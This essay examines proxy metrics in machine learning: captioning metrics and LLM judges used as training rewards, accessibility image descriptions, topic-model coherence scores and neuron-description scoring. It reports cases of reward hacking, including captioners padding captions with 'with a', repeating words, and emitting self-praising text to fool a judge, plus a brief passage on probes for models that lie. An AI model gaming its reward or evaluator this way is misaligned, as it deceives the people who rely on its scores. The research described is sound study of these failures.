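A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the same reasoning to select the lies. Cooney and colleagues consider this circular, because researchers cannot prove that a model holds a belief it denies unless they already have a way to detect the lie.

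### When a shortcut is legitimate evidence

Some unintended cues are informative. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a COVID-19 detector might infer from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and therefore more likely to have the disease. DeGrave said this shortcut is "not wrong per se", but doctors wouldn't expect it. Geirhos and colleagues also concede that what counts as the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder".

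A cue is useful if it is still correlated with the property in the setting where people use the classifier, and if it adds information they don't already have. The side markers fail the first condition, while age may meet it but fail the second. If being old doubles the odds of disease, a doctor who has already allowed for age and then applies a score that includes it will count age twice and multiply the odds by four.

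A cue can suit one purpose but not another. A chest tube is good evidence of a collapsed lung, so a researcher counting past cases could reasonably let a classifier use it. It doesn't help an emergency department find untreated patients, because a tube usually means a doctor has already found the problem.

Cooney and colleagues make a similar distinction for probes. A probe that responds to misbehavior in general could help auditors look for hidden goals, even if it doesn't detect lying specifically, but it could not support a confident claim that a model lacks a particular goal. A probe that responds to disobedience would do worst when the model is instructed to say something false.

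A classifier that uses the intended cue may still not be useful. A COVID-19 detector that used only the lungs would still miss infected patients whose lungs look normal, and DeGrave points out that hospitals mostly diagnose the disease with laboratory tests. The hospital algorithm could have relied entirely on sound predictors of cost and passed every test of this kind. Its fault was exposed only by a comparison with patients' health.

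## Experiments that train captioning systems on their own metric

Caption quality can't be checked against an outside record such as a medical file or arrest record. Researchers usually validate a captioning metric by checking whether it ranks existing captions as people do. Some have used a harsher test, training a captioner to score higher on the metric and then reading its captions. If the captions get worse as the score rises, the metric was measuring something other than quality. This training can produce captions unlike any that people had used to check the metric, which is the condition for extremal Goodhart.

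### How metrics score a caption

Most metrics compare a caption with references, which are captions that people wrote for the same picture. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures the share of the caption's words and short phrases that also occur in a reference. It limits the credit for repeating a word and penalizes captions that are too short.

Suppose an archive's only reference caption for a picture is "a small ferry sinking near the harbor", and two programs each write a caption for the picture. BLEU-2 is the geometric mean of the share of a caption's single words and the share of its word pairs that match the reference.

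| Caption | Words matched | Word pairs matched | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a small ferry docking near the harbor" | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 0.76 |
| "passenger boat goes down outside the port" | 1 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 |

The first caption scores far higher even though it is wrong about the one thing that matters. Adding more references would help if one of them happened to use "boat" or "port".

BLEU also gives "near the" as much credit as "small ferry". In 2015, Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh proposed CIDEr, a metric that gives less weight to common phrases. It lists each sentence's phrases of one to four words and weights each phrase by the logarithm of the total number of images divided by the number whose references contain the phrase. Among 1,000 images, a phrase found in the references for 500 gets a weight of ln 2, or 0.7, and a phrase found in the references for five gets ln 200, or 5.3.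 A caption's score is the average similarity between its weighted list and those of its references.

SPICE compares the content of captions, not their wording. It parses "a red boat near a pier" into two objects (boat, pier), an attribute (the boat is red) and a relation (the boat is near the pier), then measures how well these match the objects, attributes and relations in the references.

CLIPScore rates a caption without using reference captions. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on images and captions from the web to give matching pictures and texts similar embeddings. The score depends on how similar the caption's embedding is to the image's.

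Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025), in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, compared captioning metrics with experts' ratings of captions in the Flickr8k-Expert collection. On a scale where 0 means no relation between a metric's ranking and the experts' ranking and 100 means full agreement, BLEU-4 (which uses phrases of up to four words) scored 30.8, CIDEr 43.9, SPICE 44.9 and CLIPScore 51.2. CLIPScore would be the safest of the four to use as a reward if agreement with people were the right test.

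### Captions that end in "with a"

The experiments first train a captioner to predict each next word of human captions, then train it further by reinforcement learning, with the metric as the reward. In a common version, the captioner generates two captions for a picture, one by always choosing the most probable next word and the other by sampling words according to their probabilities. If the sampled caption scores higher, training makes the captioner more likely to produce it.

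Li, Chen and Liu (2019), in *Meta Learning for Image Captioning*, examined captioners trained with CIDEr as the reward on COCO, a standard set of about 123,000 photographs with five human captions each. The average CIDEr score (multiplied by 100, as is usual) rose from 110.2 without this reward to 120.9 with it, but some captions broke off after "a". For one picture, "a red fire hydrant in the snow with a" scored 2.57, while the human caption "a fire hydrant and sign covered in snow" scored 2.10. For another, "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink and a" scored 1.80, while a complete human sentence scored 1.05.

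Li and colleagues attribute these endings to CIDEr, which penalizes captions that are too short and gives little weight to common phrases. When a system has no further detail to add, it can therefore lengthen a short caption by ending it in "with a" with little penalty, and the phrase may even match a reference caption.

The original CIDEr formula has no length penalty, so the captioners were presumably trained on a variant called CIDEr-D. Vedantam and colleagues designed that variant to resist gaming. They had noticed that basic CIDEr sometimes favored long sentences that repeated likely words, so they limited the credit for repetition and multiplied the score by

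e^(−*d*² / 72)

where *d* is the difference in length, in words, between the caption and a reference. Against a ten-word reference, "a red fire hydrant in the snow" is three words short and keeps 88% of its score. With the two extra words it keeps 99%. The padding therefore pays whenever it lowers the rest of the score by less than about 11%. A defense against one kind of bad caption had made another kind profitable.

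Training on metrics also seems to make captions less specific. A caption that suits many similar pictures is a safe way to match references. Li and colleagues measured how often a captioner gave its caption a higher probability for the picture it described than for any other test picture. This happened for 38.9% of captions after training on the sum of CIDEr and SPICE, and for 55.6% after training on human captions without a metric. The gap may overstate the harm from the metrics, because the captioner trained without them had also learned to give low probability to captions of other pictures. Still, the captioner trained on the metrics wrote "a dog jumping in the air to catch a frisbee" for two photographs, although in one the dog already had the frisbee in its mouth.

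To fix this, the researchers combined the two kinds of training, using a method that takes separate steps toward each goal. This raised the retrieval figure to 56.9%, with a CIDEr score of 121.0. Part of the retrieval gain is by design, since this captioner too learned to give low probability to captions of other pictures.

### Why combining CIDEr and SPICE helped

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) tried the metric SPICE as a reward in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*. SPICE was a reasonable choice because older metrics ranked the best programs in a 2015 competition above human captions, and SPICE did not. But the captioner trained on it wrote long, repetitive sentences. For a photograph of a fire truck, it wrote about a "red double decker bus" and then kept adding buses and streets until it reached the 30-word limit. SPICE gives little weight to grammar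 and doesn't penalize a caption for repeating a relation.

Liu and colleagues distinguished two requirements for a good metric. It should give high scores to captions that people consider good, and people should consider its high-scoring captions good. SPICE met the first requirement but not the second, and this distinction also explains most of the later results. Tests on existing captions mostly check the first requirement, because nobody has yet written the strange captions that score highly but that people consider bad.

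They then trained a captioner on an equally weighted combination of SPICE and CIDEr, called SPIDEr, and tested it on 492 pictures. Three people rated each caption as bad, okay, good or excellent, and the majority rating counted. Of the captions from ordinary training, 38% were rated okay or better. The SPIDEr captions did significantly better (*p* < 0.001). They also beat captions from a system trained on a mixture of BLEU, CIDEr and two other overlap metrics, by four percentage points (*p* = 0.014), even though that system scored higher on all the standard metrics. All the systems did far worse than human captioners, whose captions were rated okay or better 87% of the time.

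Training on a metric can therefore improve captions, and even the mixture of overlap metrics beat ordinary training. Combining SPICE and CIDEr helped because they have different weaknesses, so a caption that exploits one tends to lose points on the other. Repeating "on the street" doesn't lower a caption's SPICE score, but it does lower the CIDEr score as the sentence fills with phrases that match no reference. SPICE in turn penalizes a stray "with a" as a relation without a match, which CIDEr penalizes only slightly.

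This protection is partial. Li and colleagues used essentially the same combination, and one of their captions still read "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink in a". The rating study didn't include captions from systems trained on CIDEr or SPICE alone, so it doesn't measure how much the combination improved on either metric.

### The Cobra Effect study

SPICE and CIDEr agree only moderately with human ratings, which might explain the failures. In *Cobra Effect in Reference-Free Image Captioning Metrics*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested newer metrics that agree more closely with human ratings. The title refers to a story about colonial Delhi, where a bounty on dead cobras supposedly led people to breed them.

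The researchers trained a small captioner on COCO in the ordinary way, then trained it further using five metrics as rewards, one at a time. All five compare the caption directly with the picture. Afterwards the researchers also computed the captioner's CIDEr score, which was not used as a reward and had been 110.5 before the further training.

| Metric used as the reward | Its score before | Its score after | CIDEr after |
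|---|---|---|---|
| UMIC | 66.5 | 74.0 | 35.0 |
| CLIPScore | 73.5 | 77.2 | 52.6 |
| BLIPScore | 45.1 | 47.0 | 68.4 |
| InfoMetIC | 40.3 | 46.3 | 47.5 |
| InfoMetIC-plus | 10.9 | 15.2 | 38.2 |

Scores improved on every metric, but nearly all the captions became strange. Before this training, the captioner described one picture as "a dog laying on a rug with a tennis ball". When trained on CLIPScore, it mentioned the rug twice and a white ball three times in a single sentence. When trained on BLIPScore, it described a bus parked beside "a tree and a tree tree next the street next".

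The fall in CIDEr is by itself weak evidence that the captions got worse, because an accurate caption in unusual words would also lose points. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that takes images, rate captions for coherence, relevance and fluency. On a 100-point scale, captions from systems trained on the five metrics scored 14 to 23 points lower than captions from systems trained the ordinary way. No people rated the captions, but the repetition is plain in the examples.

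To repair CLIPScore, the researchers collected the captions generated by a system trained on it, one for each of the 113,287 training pictures. They paired each with a human caption and retrained CLIP to tell the two apart. For comparison, they made another version of CLIPScore fine-tuned only on human captions. They tested the original CLIPScore and both new versions on experts' ratings and on a new benchmark, Flaws Caption, which provides five human and five flawed captions for each picture and measures how often a metric scores a human caption highest, with 50% expected by chance.

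| Version of CLIPScore | Agreement with experts | Flaws Caption | GPT-4V's rating of captions trained on it, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.5 | 55.2 | 14 to 23 points lower |
| Fine-tuned on human captions | 57.4 | 56.3 | 3 points lower |
| Repaired | 56.3 | 96.6 | 6 points higher |

The version of the metric that agreed best with experts was not the best reward. A系统 trained on it described a cutting board with the word "wooden" eleven times in a row, while one trained on the repaired version wrote "a wooden cutting board with some wooden utensils". The one-point difference in the two versions' agreement with experts did not predict this.

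The reason is that a metric can do well on Flickr8k-Expert by judging whether a fluent sentence fits a picture. People wrote all the captions that the experts rated, some of them for other pictures, as Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues explain in *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation*. The metric therefore never has to mark down a sentence that names the right objects five times.

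The 96.6 figure makes the repair look more effective than it was, because the metric had been trained on similar flawed captions. A captioner trained on the repaired metric wrote better captions, which is stronger evidence that the repair helped. But this was only one round of training with one small captioner, and more training might expose a flaw that the first round didn't.

### Judges and questions as rewards

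The captioners in these studies are now outdated. Current ones are vision-language models, which are language models that also take images, and they can write whole paragraphs. CIDEr is useless for captions that long. Sarto and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 scored 69.6 when asked to be brief and 0.3 when its captions averaged about 50 words. The longer captions scored so low because COCO's reference captions are about ten words long.

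Developers have therefore turned to other rewards. The simplest is a grade from a vision-language model that judges the caption. Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) tried this in *RubiCap*, using a judge that compared each caption with a reference and graded it from 0 to 10. After training, captioners with two and three billion parameters responded to most test pictures with a stock text that praised itself and described nothing. It included the sentence "This image description is absolutely correct and complete". In one setting, a stronger judge preferred the three-billion-parameter captioner's output to the untrained model's in only 7.8% of comparisons.

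The problem remains when a stronger judge is used in training, and it may be harder to notice. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro Preview to grade the captions of a 32-billion-parameter model. The grades rose quickly, and the captions contained fewer false claims. But they also became much shorter and left out more of what was in the picture, especially when the judge had no reference to compare them with.

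A judge can miss omissions because they leave no text to check. When Gemini checked another set of captions from the same project, it found an average of 0.80 missing facts per caption with human references and 0.44 without them. A captioner graded without references therefore loses more points by including a detail that may be wrong than by leaving it out.

In *ClaimDiff-RL*, the judge lists the points on which the caption and a reference differ instead of giving a single grade. It checks each point against the picture and records which text is wrong and how badly. One reward compares the captioner's errors with those in the reference, and another counts only the captioner's errors. The table gives results on a separate public benchmark as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

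| Reward | Average F1 | F1 for counting objects |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 69.5 | 44.1 |
| Single grade, with a reference | 67.9 | 37.0 |
| Single grade, without a reference | 65.8 | 31.1 |
| Captioner's errors compared with the reference's | 71.5 | 49.8 |
| Captioner's errors only | 69.3 | 45.6 |

Even this reward needed extra rules, because captioners can avoid definite errors by hedging ("possibly", "A or B") or fill space by repeating themselves. The judge is instructed to count both as errors, and frequent hedging incurs a further penalty. Someone also has to decide how much a false claim matters compared with an omission. As *ClaimDiff-RL* increased the penalty for severe errors, false claims fell from 2.18 to 1.32 per caption and missing facts rose from 0.49 to 0.92. No metric can determine the right balance, which depends on who will use the caption.

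Gemini both graded the captions in training and counted these errors afterwards, so the counts are less independent than they look. Human experts agreed with 87% of its individual decisions in a sample of about 300. But its counts of missing facts had a correlation of only 0.33 with GPT-5.2's, compared with 0.54 for false claims, so the figures for missing facts are less reliable.

Another approach is to reward usefulness directly. In *CapRL* (2025), a language model answers questions about a picture from its caption alone, and the reward depends on those answers. This was meant to avoid judges that favor long or short captions. *CapRL++* (2026) extends the method to video and reports unstable training with the older, judge-based rewards.

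Question answering is closer to a purpose than word overlap is, but it can also be a poor guide. A longer caption has more chances to contain an answer, and an invented detail goes unpenalized unless a question touches on it. *CCCaption* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning has made captions too wordy and prone to severe hallucination, and it proposes separate rewards for completeness and correctness. Huang and colleagues noticed that a released CapRL model often ended its captions with the remark that they "should provide a pure text model with sufficient information" to answer questions. The remark may not have raised the reward, but it plainly comes from the training setup and gives a reader no information about the picture.

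The best results so far come from rewards that split quality into specific checks. In *RubiCap*, five vision-language models describe each picture. Another model call identifies what at least three of them agree on and what the captioner missed, then turns each gap into a yes-or-no criterion, such as whether the caption mentions the writing on a cake. The reward is the share of criteria met, so text that only praises the caption, such as "Absolutely correct and complete", earns nothing. Serious failures count up to three times as much as minor ones.

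A judge not used in training preferred the resulting seven-billion-parameter captioner to its untrained version in 70.8% of comparisons, and human experts ranked it above the alternatives they saw. To test a practical use, Huang and colleagues trained new vision-language models on about 3.5 million images with captions from either their captioners or GPT-4V. The models trained on *RubiCap* captions averaged 43.0 to 43.2 across nine benchmarks, compared with 41.8 for training on GPT-4V captions. The gain is small, but the benchmarks used neither the criteria nor the judge.

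### What captioning papers still report

Evaluation has changed more slowly than training. Berger and colleagues reviewed 314 papers on English image captioning, published up to 2024, and counted 71 automatic metrics. Most of the papers relied on just five: BLEU, CIDEr, SPICE, and two other overlap metrics, METEOR and ROUGE. Other metrics have recently become more common, but human evaluation has declined since 2015. Only 94 papers (30%) used it, and only six of those reported how well the raters agreed.

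The five metrics are weak even at judging captions from models that weren't trained to maximize them. In one test, people corrected captions written by models, and each metric scored both versions. BLEU-4 gave the corrected version the higher score 49.8% of the time, no better than chance. The figure was 54.3% for CIDEr, 67.6% for SPICE and 80.8% for CLIPScore. A researcher who only wants to compare finished captions would do well to switch to CLIPScore, but Ma and colleagues' captioner shows the risk of using it as a training reward.

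The same caution applies to the metric that Berger and colleagues built, a weighted sum of nine others. It agreed with human ratings better than any single metric on all five collections they tested. The fitting procedure gave some overlapping metrics negative weights, including −0.15 for CIDEr. Negative weights are sensible for predicting ratings of existing captions, but if the metric were used as a training reward, a captioner could increase its reward by lowering its CIDEr score while keeping the other eight scores unchanged.

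Agreement with raters on existing captions is therefore not enough to show that a metric is suitable for training. Anyone who proposes a metric as a reward could train a captioner on it and publish people's ratings of the resulting captions. Liu and colleagues did this in 2016 with 492 pictures and three raters for each.

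## Studies of what readers get from descriptions

Captioning metrics mostly approximate the judgments of people who can see the picture. *A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* (2026) warns that blind and low-vision people, who rely on image descriptions, may prefer a different style or content, so a metric can give low scores to the descriptions that help them most. Researchers can learn which descriptions help by asking these readers, or by testing whether a description helps them do a task.

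### Adding to a picture or replacing it

A photograph in Wikipedia's article on bananas has two texts. The text below it explains that Cavendish bananas are the main variety on the world market. The alt text, which screen readers (programs that read web pages aloud) use in place of the image, mentions several bunches of bananas in a grocery store. *Concadia* (Kreiss, Fang and colleagues, 2021) calls the first a caption, because it adds to a picture the reader can see, and the second a description, because it replaces the picture.

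By this definition, most "captioning" programs write descriptions, because the people who wrote their training examples saw each picture without context. Berger and colleagues note that papers on captioning often leave the purpose implicit. In the photo archive, "a boat on the water" is a description, but the reader looking for the ferry accident needed a caption.

A website without image descriptions might use its captions instead. Kreiss and colleagues estimated from a sample of 10,000 articles that 91% of the images on English Wikipedia had a caption and only 6% had alt text, some of which was just the words "alt text". To test whether one kind of text can replace the other, they showed crowdworkers pictures from a set of 300, each with either a caption or a description. Participants rated how well the text would help someone imagine the picture, and how much they had learned from the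 text that the picture didn't show.

The 277 people in the analysis rated descriptions higher on the first question and captions higher on the second. The same was true of texts written by a small model trained separately for each purpose. People also rated the model's descriptions higher than human-written captions for helping them imagine the picture. That comparison somewhat favors the model, because participants could skip a text that seemed unrelated to the picture, and they skipped the model's texts more often. Still, which text is better depends on the question, so no single quality score can be right for both purposes.

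### The article around the picture

A description's usefulness may also depend on where the picture appears. *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a picture of a park with a gazebo in the center and a sculpture in the foreground. A description of the gazebo's roof and six sides suits an article on gazebos but is little help in an article on sculpture.

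The researchers placed each of 18 images in three different Wikipedia articles and had crowdworkers write descriptions. Sixteen blind and low-vision people then rated 68 of the descriptions, with four people rating each one. The raters read the article first, then rated the description's overall quality, how well they could imagine the image, and whether the details were relevant, among other things. Relevance predicted the overall rating about as strongly as imaginability did (coefficients of 0.44 and 0.42). If context didn't matter, imaginability alone should have predicted the overall rating.

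This evidence is indirect because the study doesn't measure how much worse a description works in another article. Participants rated each description only in the article it was written for. The same people also gave all the ratings at once, and someone who likes a description may rate it highly on everything, as the schoolchildren did when they rated their classmates.

The researchers then compared people's overall ratings with CLIPScore, which measures how well a text matches an image. They also tried a version that includes the description's similarity to the article and gives credit for what the image adds to the article. The table shows the correlations.

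| Who rated the descriptions | CLIPScore | CLIPScore with the article |
|---|---|---|
| Blind and low-vision people | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Sighted people, before seeing the image | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Sighted people, after seeing the image | 0.14 | 0.33 |

CLIPScore did distinguish matching descriptions from mismatched ones, as its average fell from 0.73 to 0.43 when the researchers shuffled the pairs. But it barely predicted which of the matching descriptions people found useful. With only 68 descriptions, these correlations are imprecise, and even the 0.20 could be due to chance. *CANVAS* (2026) cites a later study that similarly found that automatic metrics only weakly captured blind and low-vision people's preferences among descriptions by language models.

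A second metric, SPURTS, scores the style of a text without using the picture. Its scores correlated with the blind and low-vision participants' overall ratings, seemingly largely because SPURTS gives longer texts higher scores and these participants tended to prefer longer descriptions. Length alone explained 15% of the variation in their ratings, and adding SPURTS raised this only to 17%. Sighted raters showed no preference for length. Popular guidelines often recommend short descriptions, so a website that follows them could be giving blind readers less than they want.

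### Errors that readers cannot check

Someone who can't see a picture can judge whether a description of it is relevant, clear and detailed enough, but often can't judge whether it is true. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied 20 blind and low-vision people who used an app for two weeks in late 2024. The app, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, described their photographs and answered questions about them. Participants rated their satisfaction and trust, and the researchers checked the app's descriptions and answers against the photographs.

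Of the app's first descriptions, which were limited to one sentence, 92% contained no invented details. But the app answered 468 of the 549 follow-up questions that were answerable from the photographs, and 122 of those answers (26%) contained something false. It did worst at reading text, where its mistakes included wrong cooking times and a medicine dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg. Participants still rated their trust at 3.76 out of 5 on average, and they gave one of the two lowest trust ratings to only 26 of 446 entries.

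Those low ratings typically came when a participant could check the answer. One person asked whether some cheese had blue mold, and the app said none was visible, but a friend nearby saw some. Another boarded a plane with the wrong seat number and gave the lowest satisfaction rating. If the app gave a wrong dose and nobody checked it, the error would not lower the ratings.

Readers' ratings do reflect accuracy to some extent. In an earlier study by the same group, with an older captioning model, only 32% of descriptions got the top mark for accuracy, and average satisfaction was 2.76 out of 5, compared with 4.13 for GPT-4o. Ratings can therefore show a large difference between systems even if they don't reflect many individual errors. The trust ratings covered whole conversations, including the mostly accurate first descriptions, so they don't show how much people trusted the false answers.

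Newer models probably make fewer mistakes. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) found that recent models' descriptions of photographs were about as good as the top-ranked human ones. Films are harder for models to describe. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), Rios, Fischer and Ebling had professional describers review Italian and German scripts that tell blind viewers what is happening on screen. Scripts from GPT-4o and Qwen models had far more errors than human scripts. They mixed up characters and included invented events, which a blind viewer could easily take for part of the story.

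Fewer errors don't make the remaining ones easier to find. In interviews for *More Than Just Access* (2026), blind and low-vision users described checking answers against what they already knew, which helps least when the subject is new to them. In *Say It My Way* (2026), people repeated a question or tried another AI tool. For something as serious as a medication label, they preferred to ask a sighted person or compare several tools. One participant trusted the app's reading of text on packages because "the app would not invent information." Participants in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) often blamed themselves for plainly bad answers because they couldn't tell whether the photograph or the prediction was bad.

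### When readers prefer the confident description

Readers who can't check a description have to judge it by how it is written, which can lead them to trust the wrong one. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024) had 20 blind and low-vision people and 20 sighted people rate answers by GPT-4V, Gemini and expert human describers. The blind and low-vision raters found answers from all three sources highly plausible, at an average of 0.84 out of 1. In interviews, they said that detail made an answer seem more correct and expressions of doubt made it seem less correct. The experts and GPT-4V often expressed doubt because the photographs were poor. Gemini did so less often, and raters trusted its answers even though they were short.

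Raters can reasonably prefer detail, because a longer description usually tells the reader more. But penalizing doubt is riskier, because an honest describer often has to say that they can't tell what a blurred photograph shows. A developer who used such ratings as a training reward would probably teach a model to stop expressing uncertainty.

In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tried to help readers check image descriptions by letting them compare several. Three models each described nine difficult images three times, which gave nine descriptions for each image. Fifteen blind and low-vision people then looked for unreliable claims, which could be false, speculative or matters of opinion. For each image, they had either one description, all nine, or a merged description with a summary of where the nine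 agreed and disagreed.

| What participants read | Claims flagged per image | False claims flagged (total) | Sound claims flagged by mistake (total) | Reliability rating, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 7 | 5 | 5.78 |
| Nine descriptions | 2.24 | 42 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Summary and merged version | 2.62 | 63 | 13 | 3.93 |

When given a single description, participants mostly objected to missing details. One participant judged a chart's description very reliable because it avoided words like "perhaps", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. When given several descriptions, participants flagged almost only claims on which the descriptions differed.

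The improvement is partly due to nine descriptions containing more false claims to find than one does. Disagreement between models is also an imperfect sign of error. One participant flagged a correct statement about Romania because only some of the models had mentioned it. If all three models misread a label in the same way, the summary would list the mistake as an agreement. Comparing descriptions can make readers more careful, but someone has to check the descriptions against the picture to learn how often they are true.

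### Finding the word that doesn't belong

Topic models summarize collections of documents. A topic model finds sets of words that tend to occur in the same documents, called topics, and represents each document as a mixture of them. Users see each topic as a list of its most probable words. A list such as "ferry, harbor, crew, rescue" could help a historian learn what is in an archive of 100,000 articles. For years, researchers judged these models mainly by held-out likelihood, the probability a model assigns to the words in documents it wasn't trained on.

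*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested whether people could make sense of a topic model's word lists. In its word-intrusion task, participants see a topic's five most probable words mixed in random order with an intruder, a word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another. Most people can pick out "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". If the topic has no clear theme, they have to guess and will be right about one time in six. A topic's score, called model precision, is the share of people who find the intruder.

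The researchers trained three kinds of topic model on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics, and had eight people do each task. In one list, seven of the eight picked "taxis" as the intruder, though the model had grouped it with "committee", "legislation", "proposal" and "republican". The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, usually had the best held-out likelihood, but its topics did worst on these tasks. The test may be part of the reason, because an intruder from one topic may fit well in a closely related one.

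Word intrusion has a more serious limitation as a test of a summary, which is that participants never see the documents. The topic "dog, cat, horse, pig, cow" would pass even for a collection that never mentions animals. Chang and colleagues therefore added a second task, topic intrusion, in which participants read a document's title and first few sentences, then chose which of four topics didn't belong to it. Here too, the correlated topic model generally did worse than the others, and its versions with better likelihood agreed less with people's judgments.

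### Coherence scores that found differences people did not

Since human tests are slow and expensive, researchers looked for a formula that would give similar results. They settled on coherence scores, which measure how often a topic's top words occur near each other in a large reference collection. The most common one, normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), scores each pair of words *a* and *b* as

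log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))] / −log *P*(*a*, *b*)

where *P* is the share of short stretches of text, usually ten words long, that contain the word or the pair. The score is 0 if the words occur together only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always occur together. If "ferry" and "harbor" each appear in 1% of the stretches and together in 0.1%, they occur together ten times as often as by chance, and their score is 1/3.

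A 2014 study found that NPMI agreed with human judgments of the topic models then in use. Developers later used it for newer models built on neural networks. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 40 papers that introduced such models. All 40 claimed that their topics were more coherent than those of earlier models, but none had tested this systematically with people.

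Hoyle and colleagues compared two neural topic models with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), an older method. They tried 164 settings for each kind of model, kept the ones with the highest NPMI, an automatic coherence score, and had at least 15 people judge each topic. D-VAE, one of the neural models, had clearly the highest NPMI. The models scored much closer together when people judged them, with D-VAE doing better on word intrusion and LDA on direct ratings of how related the words were. The researchers also repeatedly compared two random sets of 50 topics. Depending on the coherence score and the data, people's judgments of the two sets were equivalent in 19% to 48% of the comparisons where the score differed significantly.

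One cause was that coherence scores favor obscure topics. A list of stock-market abbreviations such as "otc", "qtr" and "9mo" had an NPMI of 0.56, because they often appear together in *New York Times* articles, but people rated it only 1.60 out of 3. A list that began "city, mayor, state" had an NPMI of only 0.09, but everyone found the intruder. Participants knew most of the words in over 90% of cases for LDA, but in only 70% for D-VAE. Excluding participants who didn't know the words raised D-VAE's human scores, but the coherence scores still exaggerated the differences between models.

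The participants were also imperfect judges. Only 23% found the word that didn't belong in a topic with words such as "condolences", "mourns" and "board of directors". An archivist at the newspaper would probably recognize the topic as its paid death notices and find it useful. Hoyle and colleagues concluded that evaluation should start from the needs of people who know the collection.

Newer methods check topics against the documents. *LLM Reading Tea Leaves* (2024) has a language model choose words for each document and measures how far the topic model's words differ from them. This treats the language model's words as correct, though they were closer to people's choices for long documents than for short ones. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle and Boyd-Graber, 2025) uses a test closer to how researchers use topics. People read several documents from one topic, work out what category they share, then apply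 that category to other documents, so a list of farm animals would no longer pass if the documents were about something else.

Hoyle and Boyd-Graber also had language models do the task, and the best were statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator. Using language models makes the test much cheaper. But NPMI also agreed with people when researchers first checked it, so anyone who uses a language model as the judge should repeat the comparison with people when a new kind of topic model appears.

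## Tests of the scores given to neuron and feature descriptions

The description of a unit inside a neural network summarizes the inputs that activate it, much as a topic's word list summarizes documents the reader may never open. The description "verbs about returning" is a claim about what activates the unit across all inputs, including those nobody has looked at. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have millions of features, far too many for people to describe, so researchers use language models to write and score the descriptions. These scores are also proxies, and it is surprisingly easy for a description to do well on some of them.

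### From activations to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline that follows the usual steps. They ran 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through a language model with an SAE attached and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they gave 40 short excerpts, with the active tokens emphasized, to a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, and asked it for a brief description. One feature was active in text about things returning to an earlier level, people wanting to circle back and people being forced to retreat. The model described it as marking verbs and prepositions of movement or change, often a return or reversal. Describing a million features this way would cost about $200.

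The description depends on which excerpts the model gets. Many pipelines give it only the excerpts with the highest activations, and it then tends to write a specific phrase that fits those but not the excerpts with weaker activations. If it gets equal numbers of excerpts from every level of activation, the phrase can become too broad to be informative.

Another model, the scorer, then uses the description to predict when the feature is active. In a method called simulation, the scorer predicts the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced this method in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe and score every neuron in the older model GPT-2. For example, in the sentence "The old ferry left the harbor", a feature might have an activation of 9 on "ferry",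 4 on "harbor" and 0 elsewhere. A scorer given only the description "boats" might predict 10 on "ferry" and 0 elsewhere, for a correlation of 0.90.

Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed methods that need less, two of which became common. In detection, the scorer gets a mixture of excerpts and picks out those in which the feature is active somewhere. In fuzzing, the scorer gets excerpts with some tokens marked and judges whether those are the tokens on which the feature is active. A description that names the right words but leaves out the context they need can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection.

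All three methods test descriptions of a feature's inputs, but some features are easier to describe by their effects. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words about reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs. Its detection score was only 0.6. They therefore proposed another score, based on how the model's text changes when researchers activate the feature artificially.

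### When the top examples mislead

Researchers knew about the weakness of top examples before language models wrote the descriptions. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied individual neurons in BERT, a language model from Google. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 asked what a song means. The top Wikipedia passages began with a date and reported an event, and the top sentences from novels described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher with only one of these collections could have written a confident description that failed on the other two.

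Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in the top sentences for 20 of 25 neurons (80%), but in only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. Both also found one in the top sentences for 27 of 33 random directions (82%), which are randomly weighted mixtures of all the neurons. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the top sentences for almost any direction tend to resemble one another. A shared theme is therefore weak evidence that a particular neuron represents that theme.

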